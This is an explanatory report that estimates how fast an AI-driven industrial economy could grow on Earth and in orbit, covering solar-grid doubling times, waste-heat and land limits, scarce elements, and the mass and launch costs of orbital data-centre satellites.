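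Durability matters little, however, as long as growth is fast. If the stock of panels doubled every 13 days, fewer than 1% would be more than three months old, so panels that failed after three months would hardly slow growth. Durability would matter much more if something else held the economy to yearly doublings. Half of the panels would then be at least a year old if none wore out, so if they failed after a year, the economy would have to make twice as many to double its stock. In that case, builders would probably choose thicker panels.

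The battery depends on an iron-based catalyst to speed up its reaction with oxygen. Researchers have shown that the catalyst works for hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. If it fails, switching to a simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%, which would be inconvenient but not a serious obstacle.

The factory estimates are weaker evidence than the panel estimates. Claude sized the lightest plant that could perform each step and guessed how long robots would need to build it. Binder compared the plants for the ten most important processes with today's industries. Relative to output, most were one to six times lighter, two were heavier, and the transport fleet was 19 times lighter, partly because today's lorries are idle much of the time.

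When he reran the calculation with the equipment that today's factories use, the doubling time for the 1,000 km system rose from 13 days to 32. Even if the grid and its factories each took ten times as much energy to build, the equation would give a doubling time of 81 days, still well under a year.

Known reserves of iodine and caesium would eventually run out, at around 100 TW. But the estimate's main weakness is its omissions.

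### Chips, robots and machine tools

The calculation covers energy and the factories that supply the grid, but leaves out the steel, machine tools and robots that those factories need from one another. It therefore gives an upper limit on the economy's growth rate, which might be far above the rate the economy can reach. With today's fuels, for example, the payback time for oil and gas would let the economy double every 28 days, but the same economy takes about seven months to double when Binder includes every industry.

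Binder finds that the economy would still take five and a half months to double if energy were free but every other industry kept today's methods. Machine tools and steel would limit growth. Doubling in weeks would require redesigning those industries as thoroughly as Binder redesigns the power supply.

Binder thinks that mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which need long supply chains and precise manufacturing, and whose limits are hard to work out from basic physics. Long production times would be a particular problem. If the economy doubled every 16 days and a chip took three months to make, each batch of chips would have to start when the economy was about a fiftieth of its size at delivery. Chip factories would need to be about fifty times larger than demand at the start of production would suggest, or the economy would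 have to grow more slowly.

In a forum comment on the first part of his series, Binder doubted that chips would be the bottleneck with current methods, because making them takes only a small share of the economy's equipment and firms could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He conceded that he had not investigated in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables. His answer on lead times works when the economy doubles yearly, but it is much less convincing when the economy doubles every 16 days, because a three-month wait then covers more than five doublings.

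Robots might be scarce at first. *How fast could robot production scale up*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, finds that robot output doubles about every three years on average. Output can't grow much faster until new factories open. Most parts are easy to obtain, but the supply of high-precision reducers, the compact gears in a robot's joints, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output but still very little compared with the 20 million robots in place by around the fourth year in Binder's earlier model. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise with demand, and a gear shortage seems likely to delay growth by a few years at most, since more factories would fix it.

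### How growth might speed up

Forethought estimates how quickly industry would improve as it grew, rather than designing a particular technology. Firms' production costs usually fall as they gain experience, and economists describe this with an experience curve, which relates cost to total production so far. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

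Forethought found no reliable experience curve for robots. In the studies it cites, halving the cost takes 1 to 10 doublings of production in the chemical industry, 2 to 10 in energy and 3 in the whole economy. For computer chips under Moore's law, it takes only a fifth of a doubling. The investment firm ARK Invest gives one doubling for robots but publishes no raw data. Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

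Suppose industry starts with a doubling time of one year, and the growth rate doubles after every third doubling. The first three doublings take a year each, and the next three take six months each. Growing from 20 TW to 1 PW, which is 5.6 doublings, would then take 4.3 years, compared with 5.6 years at a constant growth rate. It would take about two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and 5.3 years if it doubled only after every fifth.

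Forethought extrapolates much further. People have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, less than a billionth of the 100 trillion that Forethought thinks sunlight could power. If experience curves held over that whole range, a one-year doubling time would fall to a few days in its conservative case, a few hours in its median case, and less than a second in its aggressive case. The aggressive result is a sign that the extrapolation has left the range where experience curves are meaningful.

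The median case also conflicts with Binder's limits. Even if every process used the thermodynamic minimum of energy, all power was used beside the panels without storage, and factories required no resources to build, his solar power system would need nearly a day to double.

The extrapolation seems too fast mainly because it starts from humanoid robots, which are so new that production can double many times. Steel, cement and electricity have long histories, so their production can double far fewer times before industry reaches Earth's limits. Forethought acknowledges that other equipment might improve more slowly and hold robots back. If the extrapolation instead started from 20 TW of energy use, and the growth rate rose smoothly and doubled with every three doublings of industry, a one-year doubling time would shorten to a little over three months by 1 PW. It would shorten to about a week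 if the growth rate doubled with every doubling of industry, and to five and a half months if it doubled with every five.

A doubling time of three to six months therefore looks like a reasonable middle case once better technology is in wide use, with one month as a fast case. Going from 20 TW to 1 PW would take 2.8 years at six months per doubling, and less than half a year at one month. Even with new technology, growth would start slowly while the economy built up its machine-making industries.

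Forethought adds that growth could be faster if AI quickly developed advanced nanotechnology without waiting for an industrial explosion.

### Nanotechnology and fast-breeding organisms

In Forethought's third stage, after AI-directed workers and robot factories, molecular-scale machines would build almost any structure that physics allows. Smaller things are generally quicker to build because they have more surface area relative to their volume, so they can take in material faster for their mass. Small organisms, for example, reproduce faster than large ones.

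To be useful, such machines would have to not only copy themselves but also make the machines that make all the other machines in a modern economy, perhaps by switching at some point from copying themselves to following an AI's instructions. Forethought therefore sets aside bacteria, some of which double in hours, as possibly too simple, and looks at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days in ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. From this, Forethought estimates that robot numbers could double in days or weeks at the fastest. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doublings in Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*

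One reply to the forum version of Forethought's note argued that days or weeks should be a lower limit on the speed, because a superintelligent designer could go beyond what evolution achieved. Another proposed breeding biological robots that would build ordinary mines and factories. Both replies could be right about how fast something can reproduce, but an economy also has to move power and materials around.

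Binder thinks the comparison with organisms fails because the fastest algae, which double every couple of hours, can't generate electricity, hold a stable large structure or send energy over long distances. Nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still need batteries and conductors, which are limited by the strength of chemical bonds and the physics of electric current, so its doubling time would stay in the range of weeks. If it could do everything on the spot, the thickness of the panels would be the main limit on energy supply, and Binder can't rule out doubling in several days.

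Animals also have an advantage that industry would lack. Fruit flies and rats eat food that already contains sugars, fats and amino acids, so most of the chemistry is done for them. The equivalent for a robot factory would be a supply of finished motors and chips. Algae are a fairer comparison because they build themselves from sunlight, carbon dioxide and minerals, but they are also the least like anything that could run a steelworks.

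Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls the fruit fly comparison an "existence proof" that physical things can double very fast, but weak evidence about AI, because the answer depends on which organism one picks. That seems right, since a fruit fly shows only that no law of physics forbids a complex object from copying itself in days. Binder's solar grid example shows what one part of an economy would need to do the same, using masses and energies that others can check.

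Epoch AI knows of no other public attempt to work out in engineering detail what an economy with abundant AI labour could build, though it wants such studies to estimate development times too. Because Binder's grid has no such estimate, it is unclear how much difference the grid would make on Earth. An economy using today's methods would reach 1 PW in roughly 11 to 15 years, so perovskite film and iron-air batteries could speed up growth to that level only if they were ready well before then.

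## Finding the limits to industry on Earth

The amount industry in space has to grow to catch up depends on the ground ceiling, the energy use at which growth on Earth stops. A rough estimate of the ceiling is enough, because an error of a factor of two changes the growth needed by only one doubling.

Sunlight and land, waste heat, scarce elements or politics could limit industry on Earth. Physical limits would probably allow it to grow a few hundredfold, but people might stop that growth much sooner.

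### Sunlight and land

Binder's solar film would deliver 40 of the 200 watts of sunlight that fall on each square metre of a sunny site. At that output, panels covering all 149 million square kilometres of Earth's land would produce about 6 PW. That is 300 times today's energy use of 20 TW, or 8.2 doublings.

Nobody could build quite that much, because Siberia and Antarctica get far less than 200 watts per square metre, and panels on all land would leave no room for farms, forests or cities. But covering only half the land would still allow 7.2 doublings, just one fewer. A petawatt would take 25 million square kilometres of panels, about a sixth of all land and nearly twice the world's arable land, while 100 TW would take an area slightly larger than Algeria.

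Better panels wouldn't raise the limit much. Increasing their efficiency from 25% to about 46%, the most an ideal two-layer cell could reach, would lift output from 6 PW to 11 PW, less than one more doubling. Covering the whole planet with panels, including the oceans, would produce about 20 PW, or 10 doublings. But the panels at sea would have to survive salt and storms, and long cables to shore would lose much of the extra energy unless the factories floated too.

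Some published limits are far lower. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, put the limit on renewable energy at 200,000 to 1 million terawatt-hours a year, an average of 23 to 114 TW. The lower figure is barely above what the world uses now. They took the range from a study of how much land might be available for solar, wind and hydropower, and they say the true limit depends on how much people prioritise energy over other uses of land. Such an estimate reflects what people would probably give up under ordinary conditions, and it is not a fixed limit because an industrial explosion would change those conditions.

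### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, whether it powers a furnace or a computer. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

Spread over Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, 1 PW of heat comes to 1.96 watts per square metre, compared with 0.04 from today's energy use. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024). A petawatt of new heat would therefore warm the planet almost three-quarters as strongly as those gases do, and 1.4 PW would match them.

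How much of this heat is new depends on the energy source. Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it adds to the heat Earth has to lose. Today's reactors turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so generating a petawatt of electricity with them would release about 3 PW of heat, or 5.9 watts per square metre of Earth's surface.

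Fuel would not limit industry on Earth. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate the energy available from fusing the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in seawater, which would be enough to supply 1 PW for 500 million years. Collecting sunlight in orbit and beaming it to the ground would not help, because, as *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) points out, that energy would also heat the planet.

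Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add 0.3 watts of heat per watt of power, because Earth now reflects 30% of sunlight.

Real panels do worse because they need more area for each watt. Suppose a pasture receives 200 watts of sunlight, reflects 20% and absorbs the other 160 watts. A panel in its place that reflects 10% absorbs 180 watts and delivers 40 of them as electricity, which turns to heat wherever people use it. The planet absorbs an extra 20 watts, or half a watt per watt of electricity. On pale desert sand that reflects 35%, the extra heat is 50 watts, or 1.25 watts per watt of electricity. The true figures are slightly lower, since the air would have absorbed some of the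 reflected light.

Desert solar power therefore adds less than half as much heat as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, but it still adds some. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar power thermodynamically safe because it only redirects heat that is already flowing, but that is a good approximation only where the ground is dark. Panels on all land would add about 3 PW of heat even if the land were no paler than pasture.

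### From heat to temperature

Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming with a balance between the energy that reaches Earth's surface and the energy it radiates. If T₀ is the temperature without industry (288 kelvin, or 15 °C), Q the waste heat per square metre, S the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere and A the share that Earth reflects, then:

warming = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^¼ − 1]

With S = 1,360 watts per square metre and A = 0.3, a petawatt of new heat gives 4 × 1.96 / 952, or 0.0082, inside the bracket, which means 0.6 °C of warming. In this formula, warming reaches 6 °C, which Balbi and Lingam take as enough to collapse much of the living world, at about 10 PW, or 9 doublings. It reaches their other threshold, 42 °C, where Earth would start losing its water to space, at about 88 PW, or 12.1 doublings.

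The model treats the planet as having a single temperature and assumes that all the energy industry uses becomes heat. It also holds Earth's reflectivity and atmosphere fixed, so Balbi and Lingam warn that it probably understates the warming. Present-day warming suggests they are right. The formula gives 0.8 °C for the present 2.7 watts per square metre, but greenhouse gases have already warmed Earth by more than 1 °C, and it will warm further as the oceans heat up. One reason for the gap is that warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4 watts per square metre and is usually estimated to warm the planet by about 3 °C eventually. At that rate, each petawatt of heat would cause about 1.5 °C of warming, and 6 °C would come at around 4 PW, or 7.7 doublings of energy use.

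Balbi and Lingam also conclude that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic measure of a civilisation's energy use. That is only 0.3 to 1 PW, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. Their best-known result, that growth of 1% a year would make a planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, is more robust, because even a large error in the energy ceiling shifts the date by only a few doubling times.

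Other estimates differ mainly in how much warming they allow. Hein and Rudelle multiply 114 °C by waste heat as a share of incoming sunlight, which gives 0.7 °C per petawatt. They set the limit at 7 °C of total warming, because beyond that heat and humidity in some regions would exceed what the human body can bear. Greenhouse gases account for 2 to 5 °C of this, which leaves room for 3 to 8 PW of non-solar energy. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner allowed only 1 °C, which he estimated would take 2.1 PW. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) updated his work with a limit of 12 °C, or about 22 PW. These last two limits are 3.4 doublings apart, almost entirely because they assume people could tolerate different amounts of warming.

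Nachtrieb and Smith use the loosest limit, the point at which waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 100 °C. They put it at about 440 PW, or 14.4 doublings of energy use, which is more than twice all the sunlight that reaches Earth. At 15% growth a year, energy use would reach that level in 67 years. But growth would have stopped long before the oceans boiled, so the calculation is little help in estimating the real limit. They conclude that further growth would have to move into space. That is convenient for Smith's employer, the rocket company Blue Origin, though the same conclusion would follow from a much lower limit.

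Zhu and Zhu describe four paths for the heat that civilisation gives off. Without AI, energy use would rise past a planetary limit. With AI, they expect better logistics and management to initially save more energy than the computers use. People could then keep the savings, reinvest them in more AI so that total heat stayed near today's level, or expand until heat output almost reached the limit. Zhu and Zhu favour reinvestment. But they don't quantify the limit, and their evidence for the size of the savings is mainly examples, such as better routes for cargo ships.

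In their sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) say that Earth can absorb another 1.42 × 10²³ joules before warming reaches 1.5 °C. Earth now gains 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, so they calculate that this will take 6.5 years. Their estimate is misleading because they describe the gain as "un-emitted waste heat", when most of it is heat from sunlight that greenhouse gases keep from escaping. People use about 6 × 10²⁰ joules of energy a year, under 3% of the gain, so switching off every machine on Earth would barely change the estimate unless it also changed the atmosphere.

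Because the oceans take time to warm, temperatures would lag behind fast industrial growth. Zhu and Zhu estimate that warming the climate system by 1 °C takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules. If nuclear-powered industry doubled every year until it gave off 10 PW of heat, it would by then have released about 4.6 × 10²³ joules, enough for only 1 °C of warming. If it kept running at that level, warming would eventually reach at least 6 °C. A fast industrial explosion could therefore overshoot a safe level by several doublings before temperatures rose enough to reveal it, so governments would have to act on forecasts to stop growth in time.

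Engineers could also raise the limit by blocking sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air and shades in space. Earth absorbs about 122 PW of sunlight, so cancelling 1 PW of heat would mean blocking 0.8% of that sunlight. Solar panels on the ground would lose the same share of their light. A shade in space would need an area of roughly a million square kilometres, and building it would require a large industry in space.

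### Scarce elements

Binder's design uses little material per watt, but covering continents with it would still take a great deal. He compares the material the whole system needs at each scale with known reserves (ore that companies could mine profitably now) and with resources (a broader estimate that includes poorer or less certain deposits). All figures are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 1 PW | Needed for 6 PW | Reserves | Resources |
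|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | at most 0.19 | no estimate |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | no estimate |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |

Reserves of caesium and iodine would run out first, at 60 to 70 TW, less than two doublings from today. Both go into the perovskite layers. Seawater contains enough iodine for any scale, but extracting it would cost more. Caesium is harder to get from other sources, but Binder thinks cells without it should be possible.

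Tin and nickel reserves would run out at around 500 TW. Binder's figures suggest that copper would run short before panels covered a third of the land, though he says this would happen only once they covered most of it. Copper reserves would last to 1.1 PW and all known resources to 1.7 PW. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, and Binder's long-distance lines already use it. It conducts less well, but builders could use thicker wires.

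None of these shortages looks like an upper limit on industry. Reserves grow when prices rise and companies explore more, and an economy short of caesium could go back to silicon panels, which need neither caesium nor iodine. Silicon's longer payback time would slow growth but not stop it.

Wear is a more serious problem, because the table counts only the material in use at one time, and Binder's panels and batteries last a year. Without recycling, maintaining 1 PW would take nearly as much copper each year as the world's entire reserves. An economy close to its ceiling would have to recycle almost all its materials or build longer-lasting equipment.

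### Useful output per watt

A limit on heat restricts how much power industry can use, but people can keep finding ways to do more with each watt. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, estimates that harvesting 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would give each person roughly a million watts. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers matched its efficiency, each person's share could power 50,000 AI systems that each did the work of a brain, or 10,000 robots that each used 100 watts, as a human body does.

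Shulman values that thinking at over $50 billion a year per person. At $100 an hour, a system running nonstop would do $876,000 of work a year, so 50,000 of them would do $44 billion, which he rounds up. The price of this work would collapse if everyone had so much of it, so the dollar figure is best read as a measure of quantity. Supplying 8 billion people with his million watts each would also take 8 PW, more than solar panels covering all the land could deliver at 25% efficiency.

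Much less energy would still power a great deal of thinking. If all the energy went into computing, each person's share would run 6,250 brain-equivalent systems of 20 watts each at 1 PW, and 625 at 100 TW. Today's computers are far less efficient than brains. Zhu and Zhu put a modern AI chip at over 1,000 watts and say that it still falls short of human reasoning. If such a chip did match a brain, cutting its power from 1,000 watts to 20 would multiply the thinking per watt by 50. This would increase total thinking as much as raising energy use from 20 TW to 1 PW, without adding heat.

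Physical production has much less room than computing to become more energy-efficient, since the best metal plants already run fairly close to the thermodynamic minimum. An economy could therefore grow for a long time under a fixed energy limit if demand were mostly for thinking, but not if it were for ever more steel. Factories and computers in space could use the same improvements, so greater efficiency wouldn't much change how space compares with Earth.

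### Political limits

People could stop growth on Earth well before it reached any of these limits. For example, a cap at 100 TW would stop growth after 2.3 doublings and still allow 12.5 kilowatts per person, five times today's average.

The likely motives for such a cap are protecting land and wildlife, or fear of what a rival's factories could make. Heat would not be the reason, because even if all the energy came from nuclear plants, 100 TW would eventually warm the planet by only about 0.15 °C. At 1 PW, warming becomes a strong motive too, because 1.5 °C from waste heat would add to the greenhouse warming that governments already struggle to limit.

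Like Binder, Shulman expects competition to defeat most restrictions. He thinks some places would invite the builders in, as Dubai has done, and that others would then have to follow.

A haven for industry needs land as well as permissive rules, which limits how much industry small countries could host. The United Arab Emirates has about 84,000 square kilometres, and covering all of it with solar panels at 40 watts per square metre would yield only 3.3 TW. Going further would require nuclear power, floating panels or energy from abroad. Australia alone could supply about 300 TW from its land, three times a 100 TW cap. Such a cap would therefore need the agreement of every large, sunny country, or of whoever could force them to comply.

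### Choosing a ceiling

If the limit to industry on Earth is lower, industry in space doesn't have to grow as large to outweigh it. The table compares the number of doublings on Earth with the number that industry in space would need if it started at 1 GW.

| Ground ceiling | What could set it | Doublings on Earth from 20 TW | Doublings in space from 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TW | A political cap | 2.3 | 16.6 |
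| 1 PW | Panels on a sixth of the land, or warming of about 1.5 °C from nuclear heat | 5.6 | 19.9 |
| 6 PW | Panels on all land | 8.2 | 22.5 |
| 20 PW | Panels on land and sea | 10.0 | 24.3 |

A petawatt is a sensible middle estimate for the limit to industry on Earth. At that level, solar panels would cover more land than all the world's arable fields, or waste heat alone would be a climate problem, and either would give governments a strong reason to intervene. The low estimate is 100 TW. The high estimate is 6 PW, because growth much beyond that would require using the oceans, a great deal of nuclear heat or a sunshade.

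Industry in space needs 3.3 fewer doublings to catch up if the limit to industry on Earth is 100 TW instead of 1 PW, and 2.6 more if the limit is 6 PW. A strict cap could also make industry in space start sooner, because owners who could no longer expand on Earth would have a reason to build elsewhere. It would delay the start if governments applied it early enough to restrict the factories that make the rockets.

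## Estimating what can be launched from Earth

The simplest way to build industry in space is to make the equipment on Earth and launch it. This doesn't require mining the Moon first, and the factories that would make the equipment already exist. But satellites don't make more satellites, and they wear out within years, so capacity in orbit grows only while launches add capacity faster than it is lost.

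Most recent work on launching industry at scale is about orbital data centres, which are satellites that run AI chips on solar power and send the results down by laser or radio. Computing suits orbit better than steelmaking because its output doesn't have to be physically carried back to Earth.

### The launch arithmetic

The power that rockets can add each year is:

watts per kilogram of satellite × kilograms per flight × flights per year

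Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, estimates that a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 GW of computing, or 100 watts per kilogram. He also claims there is a path to launching 1 TW a year from Earth. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) quotes both statements.

At 100 watts per kilogram, 1 TW of satellites weighs 10 million tonnes. SpaceX designed the latest version of Starship, its fully reusable rocket, to lift 100 tonnes to low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up. Launching 1 TW a year would therefore take 100,000 flights, or about one every five minutes.

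SpaceX has launched about 7,400 tonnes since 2023, according to Fortune (2026), which cites SpaceX's IPO prospectus. That is roughly 2,300 tonnes a year, and more than 80% of all mass launched into orbit in that period. Ten million tonnes a year would be about 4,400 times as much, or 12 doublings.

The weight of the satellites matters as much as the number of flights. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues at Google, 2025) lists the mass and power of several communications satellites. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) calculates what a satellite built for computing would weigh with current technology. The table converts their figures into the number of flights needed to launch 1 TW.

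| Satellite | Watts per kilogram | Mass of 1 TW, million tonnes | Flights of 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneWeb | 5 | 188 | 1,900,000 |
| Starlink, first version | 27 | 37 | 370,000 |
| Starlink v2 mini | 49 | 21 | 205,000 |
| Turyshev's computing satellite | 17–29 | 34–59 | 340,000–590,000 |
| Musk's figure | 100 | 10 | 100,000 |
| A much lighter future design | 300 | 3.3 | 33,000 |

Van Berkel puts the next version of the satellites in Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, at 2 tonnes and 100 kilowatts each, or 50 watts per kilogram. Musk's figure is therefore about twice what SpaceX's best satellites achieve.

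Ten million tonnes is not much for industry on Earth to make. It is about the weight of seven million cars, less than a tenth of the world's annual production. The solar panels would be harder to make. Sunlight in orbit is about 36% stronger than the light used to rate panels, so 1 TW in orbit needs panels rated at about 735 GW on the ground, more than the 605 GW installed worldwide in 2025. Chips would be harder still, because van Berkel cites a projection in which all the data centres built in 2030 use well under 100 GW. An economy that could fill 100,000 rockets a year with computing satellites would already have expanded its chip production at least tenfold.

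### Why satellites are heavy

Turyshev's satellite weighs 34 to 59 kilograms for each kilowatt that reaches its chips. Solar arrays account for 17 of those kilograms and radiators for 12.5. The rest is structure, propellant, shielding, antennas and the housing for the chips.

Radiators are necessary because a vacuum carries no heat away. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and a satellite can lose it only as infrared light. A warm surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so:

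heat lost per square metre = e × v × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴ − heat absorbed

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, e is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and v is the share of the surface's view that is open space. Turyshev uses 0.9 for e and 0.85 for v, and assumes the radiator absorbs 150 watts per square metre from the Sun and Earth.

At 350 K (77 °C), a satellite that uses 120 kilowatts, about as much as one rack of modern AI servers, needs 240 square metres of radiator, nearly the area of a tennis court. Each square metre emits 651 watts and absorbs 150, for a net loss of 501 watts. At 300 K (27 °C), the satellite would need about 600 square metres.

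Van Berkel gets a much smaller radiator, 113 square metres for 120 kilowatts, because he assumes a perfect surface, ignores absorbed heat, and sets the temperature at 370 K, which Musk says chips can tolerate. Turyshev's figure is more realistic because the radiator must be cooler than the chip for heat to flow into it. Turyshev also points out that processors last longer and run more efficiently well below the temperature that would destroy them.

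At Turyshev's 5 kilograms per square metre, the 240-square-metre radiator would weigh 1.2 tonnes, as much as the entire satellite at Musk's 100 watts per kilogram. If both faces of the panel could radiate freely, the radiator might weigh half as much, leaving only 600 kilograms for everything else. Even the best values in Turyshev's ranges for current technology give about 10 kilograms per kilowatt for the arrays and radiators alone, as much as Musk's figure allows for the whole satellite. Reaching 100 watts per kilogram therefore requires better components than today's, though such components seem physically possible.

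One way to save mass is to use the solar panel as the radiator. A flat sheet that faces the Sun, absorbs all its light and radiates from both sides settles at about 331 K (58 °C). Using the panel's electricity to run a chip on the back of the sheet doesn't change this temperature, because the absorbed sunlight ends up as heat either way. At 25% efficiency, each square metre supplies 340 watts, so a 1,000-watt chip would need about three square metres of sheet.

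*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a design of this kind, with copper links between computers half a metre apart. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also expect orbital computers to end up as integrated panels, though their own design keeps the parts separate. Spreading chips so thinly would probably make them harder to shield from radiation.

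### The same panel in orbit and on the ground

A panel that always faces the Sun in orbit receives 1,361 watts per square metre, nearly seven times the average of about 200 at a sunny site on the ground. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the ratio is up to eight when the ground panel is at middle latitudes.

The panel also needs almost no batteries if the satellite is in a dawn–dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night. In an ordinary low orbit, a satellite can spend over a third of its time in Earth's shadow.

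But the panel has to be launched into orbit. Starship burns liquid methane with about 3.6 times its weight of liquid oxygen, and a full load of propellant is roughly 5,000 tonnes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that fuel costs about $8 per kilogram of payload, which is consistent with this. At their prices of $200 a tonne for oxygen and $700 a tonne for methane, $8 buys 26 kilograms of propellant. That comes to about 5,200 tonnes for the 200-tonne payload they assume for a later version of the rocket.

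About 1,090 tonnes of the propellant is methane, which releases 54 terajoules when it burns. Making and chilling the propellants adds perhaps a tenth, for a total of about 60 terajoules a flight. With a payload of 100 tonnes, that comes to 600 MJ per kilogram of payload. A kilogram in low orbit has only about 33 MJ more energy than on the ground, so most of the energy goes into lifting the rocket and its propellant and into waste heat.

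A satellite that produces 100 watts per kilogram takes 69 days to generate the energy used to launch it, 600 MJ per kilogram. At 50 watts per kilogram, it takes 139 days, and Turyshev's satellite would need between 8 and 13 months. With a 200-tonne payload and the same propellant load, these times would halve.

Whether launching solar panels makes sense in energy terms depends on which panels would be used on the ground instead. Today's silicon panels take about a year on the ground to generate the energy used to make them. In orbit they would take about 54 days, plus 139 days to recover the launch energy, which is still faster. But a ground grid using Binder's proposed film, including storage and long power lines, would recover its energy in about ten days. Counting only launch energy, a satellite would have to deliver about 670 watts per kilogram to match that, 13 times as much as Starlink.

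Such a satellite may be possible in the long run. Binder's film weighs 100 grams per square metre, so it would produce 3,400 watts per kilogram in orbit if it survived there and needed nothing to hold it in place. But a satellite also needs structure, chips, shielding and engines to keep its position, and these make current designs heavy.

Fuel would not limit the first terawatt. Launching 1 TW a year at 100 watts per kilogram would take 6 EJ of methane a year, less than 1% of the energy the world now uses. Burning it would release about 0.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, also less than 1% of current emissions.

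### Radiation, repairs and re-entry

Radiation in orbit damages chips gradually and also flips individual bits, which causes errors. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one of Google's AI chips, a TPU, in a proton beam to test its tolerance. Behind 10 mm of aluminium in a dawn–dusk orbit, they expect a chip to receive about 750 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) over five years. The chip's memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, and radiation damage caused no permanent failure at any dose up to 15,000 rads.

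That is encouraging, but it depends on the shielding. For a similar orbit, Turyshev cites a five-year dose of about 5,000 rads behind 3.5 mm of aluminium, which is more than the dose at which the memory began to malfunction. Ten millimetres of aluminium weighs 27 kilograms per square metre, so designers would have to pack chips closely to keep the shield light.

Errors are harder to prevent. By the Google team's figures, each chip would make an undetected error about nine times a year. The team estimates that running a finished AI model would then produce about one faulty calculation in three million, and thinks this is probably acceptable. Training is riskier, because an undetected error can spread through the rest of the run.

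Technicians replace broken chips by hand on the ground, but this is hard to do in orbit, so satellites would have to carry spares. Turyshev calculates that if a share λ of satellites fails each year and the rest retire after T years, the cost per unit of computing rises by a factor of λT/(1 − e^(−λT)). For a five-year life, the factor is 1.27 if 10% of satellites fail each year and 1.58 if 20% do. A satellite's chips also lose value as they age and ground computers improve. If they lose 20% of their value each year, the factor at 10% losses rises to 1.93.

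The comparison between industry in space and industry on Earth depends on the total capacity in orbit. If every satellite lasted exactly five years, launching 1 TW a year would keep 5 TW in orbit. With losses of 10% a year during those five years, the total would level off at about 3.9 TW.

Satellites in low orbit eventually burn up in the atmosphere, and most of their mass becomes fine aluminium oxide dust. In a simulation Van Berkel describes, 10,000 tonnes of satellites re-entered each year, and the dust gathered over the middle and high latitudes, warmed parts of the upper atmosphere by about 1.5 °C and altered the springtime ozone hole. SpaceX would reach that tonnage by replacing 1 GW of satellites a year at 100 watts per kilogram. At 1 TW a year, a thousand times as much would come down, and nobody seems to have modelled the effects. Recycling old satellites in orbit or moving them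 to higher orbits would avoid the dust, but both take equipment or fuel that rockets would also have to lift.

### How cheap launch would have to be

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the cost of launching a satellite with the cost of electricity for a data centre on the ground. A Starlink v2 mini weighs 575 kilograms and produces about 28 kilowatts for five years. At $200 per kilogram, launching it would cost $115,000, or roughly $800 a year per kilowatt. US data centres pay $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt for electricity. At the current Falcon 9 price of about $3,600 per kilogram, launch would cost $14,700 a year per kilowatt.

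The team thinks launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035, mainly because SpaceX's lowest price has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. The price was $1,800 when the Falcon Heavy rocket arrived, so reaching $200 would take just under ten more doublings, or about 370,000 tonnes. Launching that much would take 160 years at SpaceX's recent pace, so the estimate assumes about 180 Starship flights a year carrying 200 tonnes each.

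Falcon 9's price is a reason to doubt this curve. The curve starts from a total of 400 tonnes, and SpaceX has launched at least 7,400 tonnes since then, which is more than four doublings. The curve implies the price should have fallen to about $700 by now, but Falcon 9 still costs around five times that. SpaceX may be keeping the savings as profit, since the team cites estimates that its margins are as high as 75%.

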